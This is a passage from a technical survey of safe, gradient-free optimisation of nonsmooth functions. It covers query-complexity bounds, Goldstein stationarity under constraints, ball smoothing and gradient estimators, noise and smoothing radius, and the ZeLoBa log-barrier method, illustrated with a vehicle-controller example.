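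An algorithm that weights all points in the ball equally, as the gradient of the smoothed function does, would find an average slope of 1 here and continue. The definition is therefore more lenient than some of the algorithms designed to satisfy it. The engineer should choose r so that parameter differences of that size do not matter, and should also compare the final objective value with the starting one, a comparison the test does not include.

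### How many measurements it takes

Zhang and colleagues assumed access to gradients. Lin, Zheng and Jordan (2022), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, gave the first such guarantee for function values alone. At each step, their algorithm picks a random direction, measures the function at distance r on either side of the iterate and moves according to the difference. In order of magnitude, it needs

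d^(3/2)/(r ε⁴)

measurements, with L and Δ held fixed. One version assumes exact values. The other allows noise but requires two-point feedback.

The factor d^(3/2) is the product of d, from the variance of the gradient estimates, and √d, from the smoothness constant of the smoothed function, which is about √d·L/r. Lin and colleagues suspected that non-smooth problems might be intrinsically harder than smooth ones, where a factor of d is enough.

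Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, removed the extra √d, again with two-point feedback. They smooth the function over a radius of only about r/2 and then look for a Goldstein stationary point of the smoothed function, using up the other half of r. The method they use for that search depends on the smoothed function's Lipschitz constant, which is at most L in any dimension, and not on its smoothness constant. The count falls to

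d/(r ε³).

With ten parameters, r = ε = 0.1 and L = Δ = 1, the first formula gives about 3 million measurements and the second 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

Both guarantees hold on average over runs, and neither algorithm identifies which of its iterates is good. Lin and colleagues' algorithm therefore returns one at random. The 2024 algorithm averages a randomly chosen block of points and returns the result without ever measuring it. On hardware, the engineer would need a separate argument that this average is safe, because the average of two safe points can be unsafe if the safe set is not convex.

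Three results from 2026 show how much improvement is still possible. Kornowski (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that algorithms with access to gradients need at least about 1/(r ε³) queries in the worst case, even if the gradients are exact. An algorithm may need about 1/(rε) successful steps, and finding each descent direction may take about 1/ε² gradients. On Kornowski's hard function, an algorithm needs both, so the two numbers multiply.

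Noise does not change the order of magnitude, since earlier algorithms achieve the same count with noisy gradients. For smooth problems, by contrast, noise raises the count from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴. Kornowski's bound does not rule out faster methods for small problems, because his hard function has a number of parameters of the same order as the bound, about 10,000 at r = ε = 0.1. The bound covers algorithms that move only along coordinates that have appeared in earlier gradients, which includes nearly all those in use.

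For algorithms that measure function values, researchers already knew that the number of measurements must grow with d and with the required accuracy. They had not shown that the two factors must multiply, because a function that is hard for one reason need not be hard for the other. *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs functions that are hard for both reasons. These functions contain a sequence of small regions, and the algorithm must find the hidden direction from each region to the next, which takes a number of measurements that grows with d every time. The algorithm therefore needs at least about d/(r ε³) measurements, even if it can reuse the same noise for any number of points.

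This matches the 2024 count, but under different conditions. The lower bound applies when all queries stay within a ball known to contain a stationary point, and Δ is the gap within that ball. The 2024 algorithm can query anywhere, and its Δ is the gap over the whole space.

Liu and Luo (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, relaxed the assumption about noise. Since additive noise cancels under two-point feedback, what matters is how steep the noisy function can be. They assume only that its random Lipschitz constant has a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, which allows the variance to be infinite when p is below 2. Their algorithm shortens any gradient estimate that exceeds a set length, so that one extreme pair of measurements cannot throw the search off course. It needs about

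d^(p/(2(p−1))) / (r ε^((2p−1)/(p−1)))

measurements. At p = 2 this is the 2024 count again. At p = 1.5 it becomes d^(3/2)/(r ε⁴), or about 3 million in the example above.

None of these upper bounds covers one-point feedback, which is what a real track provides. In a rough calculation with ten parameters, a smoothing radius of 0.05 and measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1, fresh noise adds about 200 to the variance of each gradient estimate, which would otherwise be of order dL² = 10. Since the 2024 count is proportional to this variance, it would grow about twentyfold, to around 2 million. Halving the radius would quadruple the added variance. These are worst-case figures, and real problems may be much easier, but they give no reason to expect a Goldstein stationary point after a few dozen laps.

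### Solutions on the edge of a known set

Constraints change the test, because the best feasible point often lies on the boundary, where the objective's gradient need not be small. For example, when minimising x over the interval from 0 to 1, the solution is 0, where the slope is 1. The usual test is whether the gradient plus some normal vector, which points out of the feasible set, equals zero. At 0 the normal vectors are all the numbers from zero downwards, and adding −1 to the slope gives zero. In the interior the only normal vector is zero, so the test is the same as without constraints.

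It is less obvious how to combine normal vectors with averages over a ball. *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (Ding and Yuan, 2026) compares three criteria. Liu and colleagues introduced the first in 2024 for bounded convex sets, together with algorithms that use only noisy function values. Their criterion takes an average gradient v from the ball around x, steps from x by −γv, projects back onto the set and divides the distance from x by γ. The point x passes if this value is at most ε for some choice of v.

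Buzaglo and Kornowski instead add the normal vectors at x itself to the average gradient. Ding and Yuan use only feasible points within distance r of x. They add the normal vectors to the subgradients at each point, then average the sums.

The criteria can give completely different results. The table shows the smallest ε for which a point passes, on the interval from 0 to 1 with r = 0.1 and γ = 0.1.

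| Criterion | f(x) = x, at x = 0.05 | f(x) = −\|x + 0.05\|, at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 |
| Buzaglo and Kornowski | 1 | 0 |
| Ding and Yuan | 0 | 1 |

In the first example, the point is 0.05 away from the solution. Ding and Yuan's criterion accepts it because the solution is close enough and passes the exact test. Buzaglo and Kornowski's criterion gives 1 at every interior point, however close to 0, just as the gradient test does for |x|. An algorithm that projects onto a known set can land exactly on the boundary and pass, but an optimiser that has to keep a positive margin from an unknown limit never reaches the boundary.

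In the second example, the objective falls steadily as x goes from 0 to 1, so x = 0 is the worst feasible point. The first two criteria accept it even with ε = 0, because the ball around it includes the kink at −0.05, where the slopes cancel. That kink lies outside the feasible set, so a safe optimiser could not measure the objective there. Ding and Yuan's criterion rejects x = 0 because it uses only feasible information.

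If the whole ball lies in the interior of the feasible set, the last two criteria coincide, and the projection criterion agrees with them when γε ≤ r. The choice among these criteria therefore matters only near the boundary, where constrained solutions often lie.

Ding and Yuan also prove that knowing the feasible set does not remove the need for randomness. On balls, boxes and similar sets, any deterministic algorithm may need a number of queries exponential in d to satisfy their criterion, even if it knows the whole set and the objective has a global minimum in the interior. The same holds for the criterion of Liu and colleagues over a suitable range of γ. The random directions in the methods above are therefore useful, but they prevent the engineer from listing the trials in advance and checking them one by one.

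Projection keeps the iterates feasible, but trials can still fall outside the feasible set. With an iterate at 0.05 and a smoothing radius of 0.1, a measurement on the left can fall at −0.05. If the set is known, the engineer can prevent this by keeping the iterates at least one smoothing radius from the boundary. The unconstrained methods of the previous subsection ignore feasibility, so any of their trials may be unsafe.

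### Solutions under constraint functions

When the limits are functions c_i(x) ≤ 0 and not a known set, the KKT conditions need a Goldstein version. Grimmer and Jia (2023), in *Goldstein Stationarity in Lipschitz Constrained Optimization*, define one. A feasible point x is a Goldstein KKT point with radius r and tolerances ε and η if there are multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 such that

- some average gradient of f within distance r, plus λ_i times an average gradient of each c_i, has length at most ε;
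- |λ_i c_i(y)| ≤ η for every constraint and every y within distance r of x.

The average for each function can use different points and weights. The second condition ensures that a constraint with a large margin has a small multiplier.

Their weaker Fritz John version also puts a weight on the objective and requires all the weights to add up to 1. The objective's weight may be zero, and the condition then doesn't depend on the objective. This can happen even at a true solution. For example, when minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only feasible point is 0. The constraint's gradient there is zero, so no multiplier can balance the objective's slope of 1, and the exact KKT condition fails. The exact Fritz John condition still holds, with all the weight on the constraint.

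To rule this out, Grimmer and Jia require that every weighted average of nearby gradients of the nearly active constraints has length at least some b > 0. This guarantees the objective a positive weight, but converting a Fritz John point to a KKT point loosens the tolerances. For L = 1, r = ε = 0.1 and b = 0.5, tolerances of 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.375 and 1.125. The second tolerance is proportional to r, so reducing r to 0.01 lowers it to about 0.11.

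The two tolerances must be compatible. Ding and Yuan consider minimising −x subject to x ≤ 0. The point 0 is an exact KKT point with multiplier 1. For it to be a Goldstein KKT point, the multiplier λ must be at least 1 − ε, and λr must be at most η, because the constraint function reaches r within the ball. With r = ε = 0.1, no λ meets both conditions if η is below 0.09. A Goldstein condition is therefore not always easier to satisfy than the exact one. The log-barrier method's guarantee can be interpreted in a similar Goldstein sense, with the multipliers coming from the barrier.

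To find such points, Grimmer and Jia apply an unconstrained method repeatedly. At a feasible iterate x_k, they consider the function

h(z) = max{f(z) − f(x_k), c_1(z), …, c_m(z)},

which equals zero at x_k. Any point where h is negative has a lower objective than x_k and satisfies every constraint. The algorithm looks for a step of length r that lowers h by more than rε/4. If it finds one, the new iterate is both better and strictly feasible. If it finds a short average gradient of h instead, x_k satisfies the Fritz John condition.

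The number of gradient evaluations again grows like 1/(r ε³), up to a logarithmic factor, but the constants are large. For L = Δ = 1, r = ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for the randomised version is about 46 million evaluations.

All the iterates are feasible, but the points the algorithm tries between them may not be. It evaluates gradients at random points within distance r, and it checks h at a candidate point before that point is known to be feasible. With L = 1 and r = 0.1, a constraint can rise by 0.1 over that distance, but an accepted step guarantees a margin of only 0.1 × 0.1/4 = 0.0025.

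An engineer who knows L could fix this by replacing each constraint with c_i(x) + Lr ≤ 0. Every iterate would then have a margin of at least Lr, so every point within distance r of it would be safe. The starting point would need that margin too, so r could not exceed the radius certified there, which was 0.05 in the car example. A black-box version would need extra margin for the further measurements it uses to estimate each gradient. Tightening the constraints also gives up some performance. With L = 10 and r = 0.01, the algorithm would have to keep the car within 1.9 m of its path at every iterate, instead of the real limit of 2 m.

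## Smoothing the function by averaging over nearby points

A function with kinks lacks a gradient at some points, but its average over a small ball around each point has a gradient everywhere. For a smoothing radius ν > 0, the smoothed function is

f_ν(x) = E[f(x + νb)],

where b is a uniformly random point in the unit ball and E is the average over b. For |x| in one dimension, the ball is the interval from x − ν to x + ν. If the interval does not contain zero, the average is simply |x|. If it does, so that |x| ≤ ν, the average is

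f_ν(x) = (x² + ν²)/(2ν).

Averaging replaces the kink with part of a parabola, whose slope x/ν rises steadily from −1 to 1. The minimum is still at x = 0, but its value is now ν/2.

An optimiser cannot compute f_ν exactly for a black box, because f_ν averages infinitely many values. But it can estimate the gradient of f_ν from a few measurements.

### Estimating the gradient from function values

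In one dimension, f_ν(x) is the integral of f from x − ν to x + ν, divided by 2ν. Moving x slightly to the right adds a sliver at one end of the interval, where the value is f(x + ν), and removes a sliver at the other, where it is f(x − ν). The slope of f_ν is therefore exactly

(f(x + ν) − f(x − ν))/(2ν),

even if f has kinks in between.

In d dimensions, shifting the ball adds volume on the side that faces the direction of travel and removes it on the opposite side. The gradient of the integral over the ball is then an integral over its surface, of f times the outward unit vector s. This is the divergence theorem, on which *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) bases a short proof. The surface area of a ball of radius ν is d/ν times its volume, so in terms of averages

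∇f_ν(x) = (d/ν) E[f(x + νs) s],

where s is now a uniformly random direction. A single noisy measurement F(x + νs), multiplied by (d/ν)s, thus has the right mean. It is a poor estimate, though. If f is about 5, with three parameters and ν = 0.05, it has length 300 even where f is flat.

Subtracting a measurement at x removes most of this length. It does not change the mean, because s and −s are equally likely and any constant multiple of s averages to zero. The result is the estimator that Usmanova and colleagues use:

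(d/ν)(F(x + νs) − F(x)) s.

For |x| at x = 0.05, with ν = 0.1 and no noise, the forward-difference estimate (d/ν)(F(x + νs) − F(x)) s is 1 when s = 1 and 0 when s = −1. Its mean is 0.5, which equals x/ν. The central-difference estimate (d/(2ν))(F(x + νs) − F(x − νs)) s has the same mean and is 0.5 for both directions.

The directions lie on the surface of the ball, but they are used to estimate the gradient of the function's average over the interior. The two averages are easy to confuse. Chen, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Nonsmooth Composite Optimization*, define the smoothed function as an average over the surface but give it the properties of the average over the ball. For |x|, the surface average is (|x + ν| + |x − ν|)/2, which is flat between −ν and ν and has a kink at each end.

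### What smoothing guarantees

If f has Lipschitz constant L, then f_ν differs from f by at most νL, because every point in the average is within ν of x. The average distance from the centre of the ball is νd/(d + 1), which gives the tighter bound νLd/(d + 1). For |x|, this bound is ν/2, which is exactly the error at the kink at x = 0.

For a constraint, the sign of the smoothing error matters. If f is convex, f_ν is never below f, as *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) points out, so a point that satisfies the smoothed constraint also satisfies the real one. Without convexity, a point can satisfy the smoothed constraint but violate the real one. For example, the constraint c(x) ≤ 0 with c(x) = 0.03 − |x| is violated at zero, where c = 0.03, but smoothing with ν = 0.1 gives a value of −0.02 there. An algorithm that uses smoothed constraints must therefore add an extra margin of νL.

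The smoothed function also has Lipschitz constant at most L. It is an average of shifted copies of f, and moving from x to y changes each copy by at most L‖x − y‖.

Its gradient is Lipschitz too, with constant √d·L/ν. To see why, subtract the formulas for the gradient at x and at y:

∇f_ν(x) − ∇f_ν(y) = (d/ν) E[(f(x + νs) − f(y + νs)) s].

The difference in brackets is at most L‖x − y‖ in absolute value. Let r be the unit vector along the right-hand side. The length of the right-hand side is at most (d/ν)·L‖x − y‖ times the average of |s·r|. The squares of the d coordinates of s add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the average of |s·r| is at most 1/√d. The right-hand side therefore has length at most (√d·L/ν)‖x − y‖.

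Lin and colleagues note that some functions attain both this bound and the error bound νL, up to a constant. They also note that many other smoothing methods introduce a factor of at least √d too.

Since f is Lipschitz, it has a gradient at almost every point, and ∇f_ν(x) is an average of the gradients within distance ν of x. It therefore belongs to the Goldstein subdifferential of radius ν, the set of all weighted averages of nearby gradients. Lin and colleagues proved this rigorously for averages over infinitely many points. If ‖∇f_ν(x)‖ ≤ ε, then x is Goldstein (ν, ε)-stationary for f. An algorithm may instead find a Goldstein stationary point of f_ν. *Dimension-Free Decentralized Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2026) explains that such a point is also Goldstein stationary for f, with a radius equal to ν plus the radius used for f_ν.

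The table below shows the effect of the radius for |x|. The last row assumes fresh noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each measurement and uses the version of the estimator that subtracts F(x).

| | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the kink, ν/2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| General error bound, νL | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature near the kink, 1/ν | 10 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of one slope estimate due to noise | 1.4 | 14 |

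A gradient step on an M-smooth function is normally at most 1/M times the gradient, so a larger bound M on the curvature means a smaller maximum step. Where the slope is 1, the larger radius allows a step of 0.1 and the smaller one a step of 0.01.

Smoothing also helps, though less, when f has no finite L. *Constrained Global Optimization by Smoothing* (2023) gives the gradient formula for any continuous function. If f is Hölder continuous with constant C and exponent α, f_ν differs from f by at most Cν^α, and the gradient of f_ν can be as long as √d·C·ν^(α−1), which grows without limit as ν shrinks. In one dimension, averaging turns a jump of height 1 into a ramp of slope 1/(2ν) with a kink at each end. Smoothing does not make a rough or discontinuous constraint safe, because every trial still runs on the original function.

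### How noisy the estimate is

Suppose that each measurement has fresh noise with mean zero and variance at most σ². Since s has length 1, the squared length of the estimate is (d/ν)² times the square of the measured difference. The true difference is at most νL in size, and the two noise terms add 2σ² to its mean square. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, so the average g satisfies

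E‖g − ∇f_ν(x)‖² ≤ (d²/n)(L² + 2σ²/ν²).

The term L² comes from the random choice of direction, and the term 2σ²/ν² comes from the noise. Usmanova and colleagues state the same bound, but their appendix derives somewhat larger constants, partly because it also covers the largest of several noisy constraint values.

In the simulated vehicle experiment, the controller had six parameters and the algorithm averaged only 7 directions per iterate. Even without noise, the bound then allows a typical error of 6L/√7, about 2.3 times the largest possible gradient. The algorithm still improved the controller over 500 iterations, so it can make progress even when the bound doesn't guarantee that individual estimates are accurate.

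Central differences reduce both parts of the variance. An example for the part due to direction is the function L‖x‖ at the origin, where the smoothed gradient is zero. Every point at distance ν has the value νL, so subtracting the value at the centre gives an estimate of length dL, whichever direction is sampled. A central difference subtracts two equal values, so its estimate is always zero.

More generally, the central difference cancels the part of the function that is symmetric about x. The remaining part changes sign between opposite directions, and in high dimensions a Lipschitz function of this kind is close to zero over most of the sphere. The Poincaré inequality limits how much a function on the sphere can vary given its slope. Without noise, it bounds the expected squared length of the gradient estimate by d²L²/(d − 1) for d ≥ 2. For large d this is roughly dL², compared with d²L²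 for the one-sided difference. *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (2015) used central differences to reach the best possible order of convergence for convex Lipschitz functions.

Under fresh noise, central differences also cut the noise term to a quarter, d²σ²/(2ν²n), because the two points are twice as far apart. The factor d² remains because the noise does not depend on the shape of the function. Measuring at x has the advantage of also showing how much margin the iterate has, which a safe algorithm needs to know anyway.

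With two-point feedback, additive noise cancels and the variance no longer depends on ν. The optimiser can then make ν very small, but numerical error in the evaluations still limits how small. In *Inexact Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization and Applications*, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2025) allow each evaluation an additional numerical error of size up to e, such as the tolerance of a solver inside a simulator. They prove that this error adds at most d²e²/ν² to the expected squared length of the gradient estimate, which is 100 for ten parameters and ν = e = 0.001. If the error also varies systematically from point to point, it can bias the gradient estimate by up to de/ν.

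In some problems, two measurements cannot share the same noise. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) studies the case where the noise distribution depends on the point, so x + νs and x − νs need separate noise draws.

### Why the radius cannot simply be large

Under fresh noise, a large radius is attractive because the noise variance falls as 1/ν² and the curvature as 1/ν. If safety were no concern, the engineer would only have to weigh these gains against the error νL. But the optimiser measures the function at distance exactly ν from the iterate, in random directions. To be sure that these trials are safe, it needs

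ν ≤ margin/L,

the radius of the certified ball from the first section. Setting ν to this limit and asking for a typical error of at most ρL in the gradient gives

n = (d²/ρ²)(1 + 2σ²/margin²).

The result no longer depends on the Lipschitz constant, only on the size of the noise relative to the margin. The table shows the result for L = 10, σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, which give a gradient error of about 5.

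| Margin | Largest safe ν | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 324 |
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | about 29,000 |

Each direction takes two measurements. These are worst-case figures, and the part due to direction is often much smaller in practice, but the part due to noise remains. The noise part is largest near the boundary, where the best feasible point often lies. The optimiser also has to estimate the margin, and measuring a margin of 0.005 to within half its size takes about 1,600 repeats at this noise level.

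Cautiously overestimating L by a factor of ten makes the noise variance at the largest certified radius a hundred times larger.

The limit on ν applies to the objective too, because each trial measures the objective and the constraints together. In the car example, the optimiser must use the yaw rate's certified radius of about 0.017 even when estimating only the gradient of the driving score. A log-barrier method keeps the iterates away from the boundary, so the radius never has to shrink to zero.

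### Other ways to choose the sample points

Many zeroth-order methods draw the points from a normal distribution instead of a sphere. The smoothed function is then the average of f(x + νu), where each coordinate of u is standard normal, and its gradient is (1/ν) E[f(x + νu) u]. Because u has a typical length of about √d, the error bound is νL√d instead of νL.

The main problem for safe optimisation is that u can have any length, so no choice of ν > 0 keeps every normal sample inside a certified ball. Sampling on a sphere guarantees a fixed distance, as *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) notes. With three parameters, a certified radius of 0.05 and ν = 0.02, about 10% of normal samples fall outside the ball. Reducing ν to 0.01 lowers the share to about 0.0015%, but 1,000 samples still have a 1.5% chance of including at least one uncertified trial. At ν =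 0.01, the noise variance is also about eight times that of sphere sampling at the full radius of 0.05.

Unbounded samples also make a solution harder to interpret. The smoothed gradient includes gradients from arbitrarily far away, so it need not belong to any Goldstein subdifferential of finite radius. *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (Lei, Pong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the smoothed gradient therefore does not directly correspond to a generalised derivative of the original function.

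*An Optimal Structured Zeroth-order Algorithm for Non-smooth Optimization* (Rando, Molinari and colleagues, 2023) also samples directions from the sphere, but avoids redundant samples by making the directions orthogonal. It uses up to d directions and rotates the whole set at random for each iterate. Each direction is still uniformly distributed on the sphere, so the estimate still has mean ∇f_ν(x).

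For a linear function without noise, central differences along d orthogonal directions recover the gradient exactly. With three independent directions in three dimensions, the typical error is 82% of the gradient's length. However, fresh noise adds as much variance with orthogonal directions as with independent ones, so orthogonal directions help most when noise is small compared with the differences being measured. Rando and colleagues assume exact function values and prove that their method has the optimal dependence on d for non-smooth convex functions. The method needs fewer iterations than single-direction methods, which saves time if measurements can run in parallel, but they can't with a single car on a track.

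The random rotation is essential for non-smooth functions. *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation* (2026) instead uses fixed sets of directions, for which the average of any polynomial up to a certain degree equals its average over the whole sphere. This eliminates the variance from random directions, but the method assumes a smooth function. In two dimensions, the four directions along the axes form such a set for polynomials up to degree three. Consider

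f(u, v) = 4uv²/(u² + v²), with f(0, 0) = 0.

This function is Lipschitz and has a kink at the origin. It is zero along both axes, so the four measurements give a gradient estimate of zero, but the smoothed gradient at the origin is (1, 0) for every radius. An algorithm that always used these four directions would stop at the origin, whereas randomly rotated ones would on average give it a descent direction.

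Another refinement for smooth functions combines slopes measured at two radii. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization* weights the slope at radius ν/2 by 4/3 and the slope at radius ν by −1/3, which cancels the leading error if f has enough derivatives. For |x| at x = ν/2, the two slopes are 1 and 1/2, and the combination is about 1.17, although |x| is never steeper than 1. Because one weight is negative, the result is no longer an average of nearby gradients and loses its link to Goldstein stationarity.

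### Soft maxima

If the kinks come from a known maximum and each run reports all the values that enter it, the engineer can smooth the maximum directly. For constraints c_1, …, c_m and a parameter τ > 0, the soft maximum is

S(x) = τ log(exp(c_1(x)/τ) + … + exp(c_m(x)/τ)).

S(x) is never below the maximum of the c_i(x) and exceeds it by at most τ log m. So if S(x) ≤ 0, every constraint holds. The ball average does not guarantee this for non-convex constraints. The gradient of S is a weighted average of the gradients of the c_i, with the largest weights on the constraints closest to violation. The same formula also smooths an absolute value, which is the maximum of a number and its negative.

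Suppose the car records its deviation from the path at 500 time steps. With τ = 0.01 m, the soft maximum overstates the largest deviation by at most 0.062 m, which is small compared with the 2 m limit. The choice of τ does not require the optimiser to run trials further from the iterate. The optimiser still has to estimate the gradient of each c_i, but if the c_i are smooth, it does not need a smoothing radius chosen to round off kinks.

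The soft maximum can have more curvature than ball smoothing. If each c_i has Lipschitz constant L and smoothness constant M, the soft maximum is smooth with constant M + L²/τ. In the car example with L = 10, L²/τ is 10,000. Ball smoothing with the same error bound of 0.062 has ν = 0.0062 and a smoothness constant of about 2,800 for three parameters. The soft maximum has the smaller constant only if log m is smaller than roughly √d, which for 500 time steps means about 39 parameters or more. It also does not smooth kinks or jumps within an individual c_i.

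Noise also rounds off the maximum of several constraints and raises it on average. If two constraints both equal −0.1 and their readings have independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, the larger reading averages about −0.044. This bias disappears where one constraint is clearly the largest. Usmanova and colleagues apply the sphere estimator to the largest noisy reading and assume that its noise averages to zero. Strictly, the estimator then corresponds to the smoothed version of a slightly raised and rounded maximum. Overestimating the constraint value is cautious, but the bias can also change the direction of the step where several constraints are nearly equal.

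### Exploration noise in policy gradients

Policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, smooth the objective by adding randomness to the controller. In each state, the controller draws its action from a normal distribution, and the algorithm shifts its mean towards actions that worked well. Wang and colleagues show in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that this amounts to Gaussian smoothing over actions.

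Averaging over nearby points smooths a function much as heat spreads, with the variance of the action noise corresponding to time. Fine detail fades first. Noise of standard deviation 0.05 leaves 95% of the height of a ripple of wavelength 1, but less than 1% of the height of one of wavelength 0.1. This helps to explain why policy gradients can make progress on an objective that has no gradient.

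The amount of noise affects training. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated hopper to stand, using noise with standard deviations of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and five random seeds for each. Training was stable at 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.005 the noise hardly smoothed the landscape, and at 5 it removed the features that the algorithm needed to find.

Smoothing can also erase the best solution. In the quadrotor task, Wang and colleagues started the algorithm at the best controller, which sits on a narrow spike in the objective. Performance collapsed after one round of training and never recovered.

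A one-dimensional example shows how an optimiser can leave the optimum like this. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, let f(x) = x except in a V-shaped well that extends 0.01 to each side of zero and drops to −1 at zero. With ν = 0.1, a central difference at zero uses the points −0.1 and 0.1, both outside the well. The estimated slope is 1, so the optimiser moves left, away from the minimum. The bound νL allows this because the steep sides of the well make L about 100 and the permitted error about 10.

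Reducing the noise during training makes sense for a single state. Wang and colleagues prove that, unless the smoothed value is constant, some slightly less noisy policy with a similar mean action does better. This argument does not extend to a whole controller, since the changes needed in different states may conflict. Recovering the original function from a smoothed one is also an ill-posed problem, like working out an earlier temperature distribution from a later one. Tiny errors in the smoothed function can correspond to huge differences in the original, so the result may depend heavily on small disturbances during training.

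Action noise also creates a safety problem that parameter sampling avoids. The certificate for a ball of parameter settings applies only if the controller runs as designed, without a new random disturbance added to its action at every time step. If the noise is normally distributed, the size of the disturbance also has no upper limit. Sphere sampling changes the parameters once, before the run, so each trial uses a deterministic controller inside the certified ball.

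## Keeping every trial feasible with a log barrier

A smoothed function has a gradient everywhere, but following that gradient can still take an optimiser across a safety limit. A log barrier prevents this by adding a term to the objective that grows without bound as the optimiser approaches the limit. ZeLoBa, the Zeroth-Order Logarithmic Barrier method of Usmanova and colleagues, combines a log barrier with ball smoothing. The objective and any number of constraints can be non-smooth, and the method needs only one-point feedback.

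### The barrier on a line

Suppose the task is to minimise |x − 2| subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1, where no margin remains. A barrier method instead minimises

B(x) = |x − 2| − η log(1 − x),

where 1 − x is the margin and η > 0 is the barrier parameter. To the left of 1, the objective has slope −1, which draws x towards the limit. The barrier term has slope η/(1 − x), which pushes x back. The slopes cancel where the margin equals η, so the minimum of B is at x = 1 − η. With η = 0.1 the method stops at 0.9, where the objective is 1.1 instead of 1. With η = 0.01 it stops at 0.99.

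The barrier also gives multipliers for the KKT conditions, as *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) explains for smooth problems. If each constraint's multiplier is η divided by the constraint's margin, the gradient of B equals the objective's gradient plus the constraint gradients weighted by their multipliers. The product of each multiplier and its margin is η. A point where the gradient of B is close to zero is therefore an approximate KKT point. In the example, the multiplier at x = 1 − η is η/η = 1, the same as at the true solution.

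The drawback is that B bends sharply near the limit. With η = 0.1, its slope changes at a rate of 10 per unit of distance at x = 0.9 and 1,000 at x = 0.99. A step size small enough to avoid overshooting near the limit makes almost no progress in the interior. For this reason, researchers long had only exponential bounds on the number of gradient steps a barrier method might need. Oliver Hinder and Yinyu Ye obtained a polynomial bound for smooth problems by limiting each step in proportion to the margin. They assumed exact gradients. Usmanova and colleagues extended the idea to noisy function values, and ZeLoBa extends it to functions with kinks.

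### The algorithm step by step

The engineer supplies a strictly feasible start, the Lipschitz constant L, the noise level σ, the barrier parameter η, the number of steps K and a number l. This last number is a lower limit on how steep the constraint is near its boundary. From these the algorithm computes

C = l²/(8L²) and ν = Cη/L,

where ν is the smoothing radius. Step k starts from the iterate x_k and runs as follows.

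1. Merge the constraints into their maximum, c(x) = max c_i(x).
2. Draw n random unit directions s. For each one, measure all the functions at x_k and at x_k + νs.
3. Estimate the gradients of the smoothed objective f_ν and the smoothed constraint c_ν from the differences. Call the estimates G_f and G_c.
4. Compute a certified margin a. For each constraint, average the n readings at x_k and add an allowance for noise, which is proportional to σ/√n. Take the largest result, add νL and reverse the sign.
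5. Form the barrier gradient g = G_f + (η/a)·G_c.
6. Move in the direction −g by a distance of min{a/(2L·k^(2/5)), 1/k^(3/5)}.

After K steps, the algorithm returns one of its iterates at random, choosing each with probability proportional to the length of the step taken from it.

After merging, the algorithm has only one margin and one constraint gradient to handle, however many constraints there are, and the smoothing removes the kinks that merging creates. Hundreds of constraints, such as one per time step, also need no larger noise allowance than a single constraint, because the upper bound on the maximum is valid as long as the bound on the currently worst constraint is valid.

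The term νL in step 4 covers the smoothing error, so with high probability a is a lower bound on both the true margin and the smoothed margin −c_ν(x_k). The bound needs to be cautious because the algorithm divides by it. Suppose the true margin is 0.02 and the averaged reading is equally likely to be 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low. With η = 0.1, the multiplier η/a should be 5, but it comes out as 3.3 or 10, which average 6.7. In their 2022 paper on log barriers, Usmanova and colleagues point out that such ratios are biased and can have heavy tails even when the noise does not. Dividing by a lower bound means the barrier usually pushes harder than necessary and rarely too weakly.

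The distance moved in step 6 does not depend on the length of g, so a large overestimate of the gradient does not lengthen the step, although it can still move the iterate in a poor direction.

The published formula takes the absolute value in step 4, so if the upper bound on the constraint is above zero, the formula turns an apparent violation into a positive margin. An implementation needs an extra check that stops the program in that case.

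On the line example with η = 0.1, L = l = 1 and no noise, C is 1/8 and ν is 0.0125. The iterates start at 0, move to 0.49, 0.68, 0.78, 0.84, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.89, and then alternate around 0.8875 with shrinking steps. That value is slightly below 0.9 because the algorithm uses the certified margin, which is 0.0125 smaller than the true margin.

### Why the trials are safe

Each new iterate lies within a/(2L) of the previous one. This distance is at most half the radius of the certified ball, so the new iterate is safe whenever a is a valid lower bound on the margin. The samples at distance ν are safe if ν ≤ a/L, which means a ≥ Cη. The proof therefore has to show that the iterates stay far enough from the limit for samples at a fixed radius to be safe.

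The proof uses induction to show that the smoothed margin never falls below 2Cη (0.025 in the example), and that *a* therefore stays at or above Cη (0.0125). The argument depends on how far the iterate is from the limit.

Suppose the smoothed margin is at least 4Cη, or 0.05. The smoothed constraint has Lipschitz constant at most L, so a step of length a/(2L) raises it by at most a/2. Since a is no larger than the smoothed margin, the step uses at most half of that margin, so at least 2Cη remains.

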